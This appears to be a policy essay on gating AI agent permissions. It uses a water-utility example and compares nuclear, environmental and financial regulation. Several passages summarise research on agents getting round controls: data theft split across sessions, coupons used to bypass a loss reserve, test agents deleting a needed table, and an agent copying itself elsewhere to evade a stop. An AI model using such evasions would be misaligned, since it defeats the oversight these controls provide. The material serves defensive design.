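In tests, the success of the checks depended heavily on the list. Muruaga applied the checks to 544 data-theft attempts from a public set of test cases. The full list blocked every attempt, but with one pair removed, 39.9 per cent got through. Another 510 attempts could do harm with a single action, and 60.4 per cent of these got through even with the full list, because they involved no combination of actions.

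An agent can also get around the ban by reading a file in one session and sending it in the next, because the record resets each session. That would be a serious gap for a plant assistant that works every day. All the test tasks were artificial, and Muruaga designed the most sophisticated attacks, so the results do not show how the checks would perform against a determined outsider.

### Reviews triggered by a change of kind

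An organisation needs whole-system reviews to look for combinations of permissions that nobody has listed. The review team examines every permission in force, what the agents can actually reach, which faults they share and whether staff could take over. It compares the results with the last review to see how small changes have added up.

No organisation can do this for every request, so it needs triggers. The six below cover changes that local reviews handle badly. Their wording has to be exact, because a manager in a hurry will be tempted to argue that a change doesn't count.

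| Trigger | When it applies |
|---|---|
| First write access | An agent gains the power to create, alter or delete anything, or send commands, in a system that it could previously only read or not reach |
| First irreversible action | A permission allows an irreversible action for the first time |
| Removal of human approval | An action that needed a person's consent can now take effect without it, even if a classifier or a time limit replaces the person |
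| Loss of fallback | Staff fail a timed test of taking over the work, miss a scheduled test, or lose the equipment they would need |
| New model | The owner or supplier replaces or updates the model behind an agent, even if its permissions stay the same |
| Fixed number of small changes | The organisation makes its fifth change to permissions since the last whole-system review, however minor |

The threshold of five changes is arbitrary, but it is better than having none. If the utility widened its dose limit by 20 per cent each year, none of the other triggers would apply. At the fifth change, the team would have to justify having raised the limit from the original 5 per cent to about 12 per cent.

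The new-model trigger could cause too many reviews if a supplier issues updates every month. The utility could first run old requests through the updated model and hold a full review only if the results differ noticeably. It would also need a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates.

An agent's reach can grow because of somebody else's decision, for example when another team sets up a server that runs every script in the agent's shared folder. None of the six triggers applies in this case, so the organisation also has to trace at fixed intervals what its agents can reach.

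### Authority that shrinks when its evidence lapses

The previous gates are for deciding whether to grant a permission. Shajari proposes Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, a method for continually checking whether a granted permission is still justified. The owner sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and within it the agent has only as much authority as the current evidence supports.

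Shajari distinguishes whether evidence is still valid from whether it applies to present conditions. A test of a trading agent in calm markets remains valid after prices start to swing violently, but it no longer indicates how the agent will behave. The system would then reduce the agent's authority, perhaps to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. It can restore that authority when the evidence applies again. A new model does not automatically inherit its predecessor's authority.

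The system numbers each version of an agent's authority so that an approval can't be used after that authority changes. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41 and the order waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, the market changes and the agent's trading limit falls, which creates version 42. The program that guards the connection to the broker then rejects the order because it carries the old number.

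Shajari tested the design in one trading prototype with a simulated broker. In the chosen scenarios, the software reduced and restored authority as intended and rejected outdated orders. This is evidence that the software follows its rules, but not that it would prevent losses at a real firm or work in other fields. The design also depends on somebody detecting the change in conditions. Separately authorised actions could still combine across agents to cause harm, a danger Shajari leaves to future work.

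Suppose a water utility tested its assistant only on river water that was never very cloudy. If a flood makes the river much cloudier, the evidence no longer applies, and the assistant goes back to recommending doses instead of setting them. That is the right response only if operators can take over during the flood, when they are busiest. An organisation that automatically reduces an AI's authority therefore has to keep a fallback that works even in the worst conditions.

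### Budgets for actions, grants and delegation

In the Irreversibility Budget simulation, a shared exposure budget kept fifty purchasing agents within their company's tolerance. Other designs from 2026 count different things against a budget.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) treats each of an agent's actions as something to insure. A program estimates the loss an action could cause compared with a safe alternative, and deducts a cautious price from a fixed reserve. If too little of the reserve remains, the agent has to take the safe alternative, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out. Chen uses the term "authority frontier" for the relationship between the size of the reserve and the share of the agent's requested authority that goes ahead.

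Chen tested this partly in a simulator with five customer-service cases, in which refusing a legitimate refund also counted as a loss. A fixed limit on each action let through 75 per cent of the requested authority, with an average loss of $287. A reserve of 700 units let through 77 per cent, with an average loss of $147. With the reserve, the company got about the same amount of work from its agent for about half the loss, although Chen chose the cases and the costs.

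The reserve needed to release half the authority varied from 289 units in the refund simulator to 6,457 in a test based on database work, where an agent could delete whole tables, so an organisation can't copy its budget from another kind of work.

Chen also ran a small live trial on a test database, with three models, two tasks and five runs of each. With a reserve of 500, the agents caused no loss in any of the 30 runs. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a reserve of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs and the third did so in two. The larger reserve covered the deletion, so the program allowed it. An exposure budget limits the loss to what someone has agreed to risk, but it does not stop a bad action whose loss falls within that limit.

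Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, charges for grants of authority instead. An agent may create as many helper agents as it likes while they work in a sandbox, a closed environment where they cannot cause the harm in question. The system deducts from a shared risk budget only when it gives one of them the power to do something irreversible. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the highest plausible chances of catastrophe from each grant, and δ is the budget, the system keeps

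*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + … ≤ δ

The chance of at least one catastrophe is then no more than δ, even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With a budget of 5 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent per grant, the system can make five grants. The utility's forty permissions at 0.1 per cent each would add up to a risk of 4 per cent, slightly more than the 3.9 per cent chance of at least one failure if the failures are independent.

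The guarantee fails if the estimates ignore how the agent chose its helpers. Wang gives an example in which half of the helpers are harmless and the other half carry twice the average risk. The average is the right estimate for a helper picked at random. But if the parent agent gives authority mainly to the helpers with the hardest tasks, and those are the risky ones, the true risk is double the estimate. The budget also limits only the chance of a catastrophe, not its size, so a fault that stopped all forty permissions would count the same as a fault that stopped one.

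Wang also calculates the risk of catastrophe when agents with authority can pass it on to others indefinitely. Suppose each agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the rest. If each passes authority to 0.6 others on average, the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs is 1.2 per cent. The chance rises to 9.7 per cent at an average of one and 52 per cent at 1.4. In the last case, making each agent 500 times safer lowers the chance only to 51 per cent, because the chain may never end. Real organisations can limit the chain's length, but the calculation supports a rule that agents should on average pass irreversible authority to fewer than one other. A defect shared by the agents also sets a minimum risk that improving individual agents cannot remove. These results come from mathematics and simulation, not from working agents.

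Muruaga's delegation budgets set six limits on each session, including how many times agents may pass work on, how much the chain of agents may affect and how many irreversible effects it may cause. When one agent delegates to another, the second receives only the access that both the first agent's permission and its own role allow. It inherits every ban on the first agent, and whatever the first agent has already used counts against its limits. It can therefore never reach more than the first agent, which limits the damage an attacker could do by taking over the second.

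### The water utility's six steps

Each gate would have treated the utility's six steps differently.

| Gate | What it stops or limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks only | Step 6, and probably step 5 | The total of many low-risk permissions |
| Minimum access with expiry | The extra reach at step 4, by keeping the scripts away from the engineer's password | Step 6, which needs the access it asks for |
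| Ban on combinations | Step 6, if the list forbids one agent both to install software and to set doses | The same combination divided between two agents, unless the list covers it |
| Whole-system review | Steps 3, 4 and 6, which all wait for the review | Step 5, which meets none of the triggers by itself |
| Authority tied to evidence | Step 6, because an operator was checking the doses when the utility collected its evidence | The password at step 4, since the scripts themselves have worked well |
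| Exposure budget | Step 6, if a wrong dose costs more than the budget allows | Steps 3 and 4, if each order or script looks cheap |

Meta's rule would stop none of the six steps as long as the assistant read nothing written by outsiders. The utility would need its own ban on combining software installation with dosing.

Only the limit to low-risk tasks has much effect on step 5, and even that depends on whether a manager thinks advice about drinking water is low-risk. The other gates respond to access, actions or losses, and advice adds little to any of them. But step 5 is when operators begin to lose practice and the case for step 6 starts to grow. The utility therefore has to schedule its first test of manual dosing when it approves the advice, so that the loss-of-fallback trigger can work later.

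An exposure budget for step 6 can be measured in water instead of dollars. The utility could let the assistant treat only as much water as fits in a holding tank, and release it only after a separate sensor confirms that it is safe. A wrong dose would then waste a tank of water instead of reaching customers. Making the action reversible in this way is more useful than estimating the harm precisely.

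### Cost, wrong prices and routine

Managers can reasonably object that these controls are too burdensome. Muruaga's checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond in 99 per cent of cases, but they blocked useful work. In simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, they reduced the share the agent completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked requests.

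Whole-system reviews need people, so they cost more. Three a year at $20,000 each would cost the utility $60,000, which is more than the $55,000 a year it could expect to lose from all forty permissions in the earlier example. On average, the reviews would lose money even if they prevented every failure. The reasons to hold them are the rare $192 million loss, which the utility could not survive, and the harm to customers that its accounts leave out. An organisation whose agents only draft reports and file reversible orders has neither reason, and could do without most of these reviews.

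Budgets depend on the reserve required for each action, and that amount can be wrong. Chen found two ways around an early version of the reserve. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, so a budget of 500 blocked it. But a $50 coupon needed no reserve, so an agent could give away the same $500 by issuing ten of them. An agent could also send a raw database command that deleted a table. The program treated it as an ordinary outside request and required a reserve of 230, when it should have required 1,000. Chen fixed the first problem by adding up payments to the same customer, and the second by having the program read the command before setting the reserve.

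Both fixes deal with tricks Chen had already thought of, and other mistakes may appear only after a loss. When nobody can confidently estimate a loss, a ban or a physical limit such as the holding tank is safer than a price.

Reviewers can also start approving requests out of habit. Claude Code's users accepted well over nine in ten approval prompts, and a committee that holds a weekly review and never changes anything may end up doing much the same. This is a good reason to have few triggers for review. The organisation can also test its reviewers by occasionally submitting requests they should refuse, such as one that would let an agent both install scripts and change dose limits, and counting how many they refuse.

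Automatic gates are not subject to fatigue, but the people who set them can still loosen them. If managers raise an exposure budget each time it blocks something useful, the budget becomes another permission that grows in small steps. Chen guards against one version of this by fixing the size of a "small" payment in advance, however much of the reserve is left. An organisation could also require a whole-system review before anyone raises a budget, lengthens an expiry date or removes a ban. Someone whose own project does not depend on the change should make the decision.

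## Gates across organisations and sectors

A water utility can review all forty of its AI permissions without learning that a thousand other utilities use the same model. Suppose an update makes that model choose a dangerous dose once in every 100,000 decisions. A utility that sets 20 doses a day would see this about once in 14 years, and its staff might blame a faulty sensor. Together, a thousand utilities would see it about once every five days. No single utility could notice the pattern from its own records, but anyone who received reports from all of them would notice it within weeks.

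The supplier knows which customers use its model, but it usually doesn't know what they let the model do or whether their staff could manage without it. A customer may not know which model it is using, because software companies build other companies' models into their own products. Most regulators oversee only one sector.

To estimate how much harm one fault could do, a body with a wider view would need to know which model each organisation uses, what authority the model has and what fallback remains. Suppose 600 of the thousand utilities use one model, 200 let an AI set doses without approval, and 300 could not switch to manual dosing in time. A fault in that model could endanger anywhere from no cities to 200, depending on how these groups overlap. The body would need all three facts about each utility, because totals from three separate surveys would not show the overlap.

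Such a list would also be useful to attackers, and permissions change so often that it would soon be out of date. Both are reasons to list only the most important permissions, such as those that let an AI act on essential services without approval.

### Nuclear plants and Regulatory Guide 1.174

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a nuclear plant may make changes such as testing a pump less often. Each change may add a little risk, and a plant can request many of them. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets out a way to judge these requests.

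Its main measure is core-damage frequency, which is how often engineers expect an accident to seriously damage a reactor's fuel. They calculate it with a model of how equipment failures and human errors at the plant could combine. Because they assess every change with the same model, the results are in the same unit and engineers can add them up.

| Increase in core damage, per million years of operation | How the NRC treats the request |
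|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers it even if nobody has calculated the plant's total, but expects the plant to focus on reducing risk if the total may be well above 100 |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the plant can reasonably show that its total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider it |

Similar limits, ten times lower, apply to accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can take protective action.

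Suppose a plant has a total of 50 and wants to test a backup pump less often, which would add 4. The request falls in the middle band, and the new total of 54 is well below 100, so the NRC could consider it. At a plant with a total of 130, it would not normally consider the same request. The first plant could make twelve such changes and reach 98, but a thirteenth would take it to 102. (The numerical limits are only part of the decision. The plant must also keep enough layers of protection and monitor the effects of the change, and the NRC treats the boundaries as approximate.)

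A plant could try to avoid the middle band by splitting one change into five that each add 0.8. Under the guide, plants should track the effects of earlier changes and assess related changes together, which makes this harder. For requests on a faster route, the NRC's *Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations* (2022) closes the gap by requiring each change to add less than 0.1 and the plant's total to stay below 100. NRC licence conditions let some plants make individual fire-protection changes without asking first if each adds less than 0.1.

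The NRC has refused at least one request because of these limits. It denied the power company Duke two more years to meet a fire-protection standard, and EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation* quotes its reasons. The added risk was about four times the maximum the NRC would accept at a plant with very low total risk, and 40 times the maximum at a plant with high total risk. Both comparisons imply an increase of about 40 per million years.

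AI has no equivalent of core-damage frequency. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because many similar pumps have run for decades, but an AI agent's failure rate depends on the task and may change with the next update. The NRC acknowledges that even nuclear risk models cannot yet explicitly include the effects of organisational performance. The guide's risk totals also cover one plant at a time, so they would not reveal a fault in software that every plant had bought.

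People overseeing AI could adopt another part of the guide immediately. Plants check whether a change introduces a new way for several systems to fail together, even if nobody can quantify it. A utility could check the same thing before granting each new AI permission.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed 17 changes to its nuclear licensing and oversight rules after a presidential order for a "wholesale revision", according to Power Magazine.

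### Cumulative effects in environmental law

A developer who wants to build a long road can apply for it in short sections, each with effects too small to require a full environmental assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to assess major actions before taking them. In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) issued regulations that barred agencies from making an action insignificant by breaking it into small parts. Agencies also had to consider "individually minor but collectively significant actions", whoever carried them out.

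European Union law has similar requirements. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for exempting peat extraction and other projects below a certain size without considering their cumulative effect.

In the United States, assessments became long and slow. CEQ reported in 2020 that a full environmental impact statement took four and a half years on average. Opponents could sue over anything an agency had left out, so agencies had a reason to include everything. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's complaint that the law had become a "blunt and haphazard tool" for opponents of new projects. The National Law Review explains that in 2023 Congress set time limits and confined the analysis to reasonably foreseeable effects.

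The larger retreat came in 2025. President Trump directed CEQ to propose rescinding its regulations, according to Pillsbury's *CEQ Rescission NEPA Implementing Regulations*. An interim rule removed them from 11 April, and on 29 May the Supreme Court decided the *Seven County* case by eight votes to none, according to NACo's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Reform*. The court held that the agency reviewing a planned crude oil railway in Utah did not have to assess the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage, because those would be separate projects.

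CEQ's new guidance directs agencies to analyse reasonably foreseeable effects, whether or not they are called cumulative. Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Trump Administration Rescinds CEQ's NEPA Regulations and Issues Guidance to Agencies* suggests this may reduce the analysis of climate effects, which often build up across many projects. Behimer and Courchesne (2026), in *NEPA Without CEQ*, describe the changes as part of a series of attacks on NEPA. In a comment on the interim rule, the Illinois Attorney General (2025) said that when CEQ relied on guidelines alone before 1978, agencies interpreted the law inconsistently.

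NEPA sets no single measure of harm and no limit on it, so an agency can approve a harmful project once it has properly assessed the harm. Another US law, the Clean Water Act, handles polluted rivers better. For each pollutant, regulators calculate the most a river can receive in a day and still meet its water quality standard, then divide that amount among the sources. They can add up the pollution because it all ends up in the same water.

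To assess AI permissions across organisations, regulators could estimate how many people would lose an essential service if one model failed, and for how long. For example, suppose 40 utilities that serve 3 million people all depend on one model and would need two days to restore service by hand. A regulator can use those figures without knowing how likely the failure is.

NEPA's history also suggests that it would be cheaper for one public body to calculate organisations' total use of AI and let each utility check its request against that figure. If every utility had to consider every other organisation's use of AI, each would write a long report about things it could not know, and opponents could sue over whatever it missed.

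### System-wide stress tests in finance

Supervisors have long tested whether individual banks could survive a recession, but these tests cannot show how firms' reactions would affect one another. The Bank of England completed its first system-wide exploratory scenario in November 2024. It gave about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms the same hypothetical market shock and asked what they would do. The Bank then worked out how their combined actions would affect the market and asked the firms to respond again.

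Some investors had expected to borrow from banks that turned out unwilling to lend them more. Neither group could have discovered the mismatch from its own plans.

Because the answers were in money, the Bank could add one firm's bond sales to another's. Supervisors can also identify each firm. After the 2008 crisis, regulators introduced a 20-character code for each company that trades in financial markets, partly because they had struggled to work out who was exposed to Lehman Brothers. AI agents have no common identifier yet.

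AI regulators could use the method even without a measure as good as money. Suppose a regulator asks 100 utilities what they would do if they lost the same model for two weeks, and each says it would hire four temporary operators. Each plan is sensible on its own, but if the region's contractors have only 60 operators in total, they can supply just 15 of the utilities.

This kind of exercise does not require an estimate of how likely the failure is, so it is easier to apply to AI than the nuclear method. But it relies on organisations predicting their own behaviour honestly, and it covers only the scenario the regulator thought of.

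### Which gates exist for AI

By December 2026, governments had adopted parts of the main proposals for overseeing AI across organisations. The table lists the closest examples and what each appears to leave out.

| Proposal | What exists | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Register of high-authority deployments | EU financial firms register their technology suppliers, and the EU AI Act will add registers of high-risk systems | What each customer allows its AI agents to do |
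| Incident reporting | California and the EU require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents | Most failures and near misses at the organisations that use the models |
| Limits on dependence on one supplier | The EU and the UK can supervise technology suppliers that are critical to finance | Any cap on how many organisations may rely on one model |
| Joint failure exercises | Banks and grid operators rehearse cyberattacks together | The loss of one AI model at many organisations at once |
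| Power to order withdrawal | The US government used export controls against two models in June 2026 | A general rule on who may stop a model, on what evidence, and when it may return |

The EU's financial register comes closest to recording all three facts a wider body would need. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must record which functions depend on each technology supplier, how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether they have a plan for leaving it. Other sectors could copy this and also ask which AI model each product uses and what the product can do without a person's approval. The register would still depend on accurate answers, and a supplier might not tell its customers when it changes the model.

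Incident reporting would probably be the most useful addition for ordinary failures. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the utility that finds a wrong dose is a customer, and the developer may never learn of the near miss. The US has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976, and offers pilots some protection from penalties for mistakes they report promptly. A utility would need similar protection before it voluntarily reported that its assistant's error had almost poisoned someone.

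International banking rules generally limit a bank's exposure to a single borrower to 25 per cent of its core capital. A similar rule could stop one AI model from setting chemical doses for more than a quarter of a region's water supply. If that model failed, neighbouring utilities using other models could lend staff to those affected. However, the cap would force some utilities to use a less reliable model, and it might protect the region less than expected because different models often make the same mistakes.

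Existing financial rules don't go that far. In November 2025 EU supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers, mostly cloud, data and telecoms companies. None was a specialist AI developer. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using a critical supplier's service. In the UK, the Treasury had not named any critical suppliers a year after it gained the power to do so.

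Joint exercises are less contentious because nobody loses a permission. North American grid operators have rehearsed responses to attacks together every two years since 2011. In 2024 CISA ran two exercises with AI companies and other organisations on responding to AI security incidents. Neither tested whether dozens of utilities could work for a week without a model they all use. Such a test would require operators to run their plants by hand, because a meeting cannot show that the fallback works.

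### The power to stop a model

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping an AI system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could run again.

Perez reports that on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The department cited national security and a way of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass.

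Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent process set out in law. No such process existed, and an order meant for some users cut off all of them.

The withdrawal was also about as easy as a withdrawal can be, because hardly anyone could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. If a thousand utilities had used it to set doses for two years, the same order could have endangered more people than the flaw. A regulator therefore needs to know what fallbacks customers have before it orders a withdrawal. It could also order a smaller step back, in which the model keeps recommending doses but operators approve each one.

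Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 recorded incidents to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of economic and social harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional means to order it, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out. The figures are uncertain because people are more likely to record some incidents than others, and both models can misclassify an incident in the same way.

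Perez proposes that organisations maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where this is possible, that governments gain emergency powers over the infrastructure agents run on, and that supervisors be able to obtain the evidence they need. He also wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI, in case attempts to stop an agent fail. An agent may have copied its work to another company's servers, so switching it off in one place may not be enough.

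### Absolute limits

Registers and stress tests help a regulator weigh the next AI permission against the total already granted. Some people would instead rule out certain permissions. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for people to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's launch systems to verify compliance.

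The limit also covers only the decision. AI could still analyse the warnings that a president receives and recommend a response, and the president might have only minutes to consider both. Human control helped in 1983 because the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a reason to doubt an early-warning system that reported five incoming American missiles. He judged the report a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more.

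*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader limit. It describes five levels of AI agent. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths the developer has written, selects which tools to use, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

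Four researchers at Hugging Face compared the benefits and risks of agents for values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people rise as users give up control. Some benefits rise too, since a more autonomous agent can do more for its user. But an agent that can write and run any code could override the controls on it, so the researchers think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following year.

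Their ban on fully autonomous agents is hard to apply because they define the term in two ways. In their table, a fully autonomous agent is one that creates and executes new code, which would include many of the coding agents programmers use every day. In the text, it is one that does so "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent confined to a sandbox. Under the first definition, the ban would have stopped the water utility at step 4, when its assistant began installing scripts. Under either definition, it could have allowed step 6, because an assistant that sets doses within fixed limits writes no code.

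A clear limit nevertheless has a big advantage over case-by-case review. A reviewer who weighs each step can always find it only slightly riskier than the last, but a ban on unapproved dosing still applies however good last year's record was. Nobody has to estimate a failure rate or know what a thousand other utilities are doing. Competitors also have less reason to exceed the limit if everyone else must follow it, and a manager who wants an exception has to ask for one openly.

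Critics can reply that any line is partly arbitrary. A dosing assistant with tight limits and a separate sensor may be safer than a tired operator, yet the ban would allow only the operator. Lines also become outdated. British law required someone to walk in front of most self-propelled road vehicles from 1865 until 1896, long after engineers could build faster ones. A permanent ban on driverless cars would have prevented Waymo from building its safety record.

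A fixed limit can also erode if officials add exemptions or define the banned activity so narrowly that little falls within it. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, for example, does not cover software that proposes targets for a person to select.

Absolute limits make most sense when a single mistake would do enormous, irreversible harm, when nobody could collect enough evidence to justify the risk, and when people can recognise a violation. Nuclear launch meets the first two conditions and partly meets the third, because a government can monitor its own officials more easily than another government's software. The case for an absolute limit is less clear for drinking water, because a holding tank can make a wrong dose of treatment chemicals harmless.

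For cases like that, a regulator could set a condition instead of banning the technology. An AI could set doses without approval only if the plant's staff had taken over by hand, quickly enough, at least once in the past six months. Any interval would be arbitrary, but the rule would still apply to a much better model, and a utility could not satisfy it by citing the model's good record.
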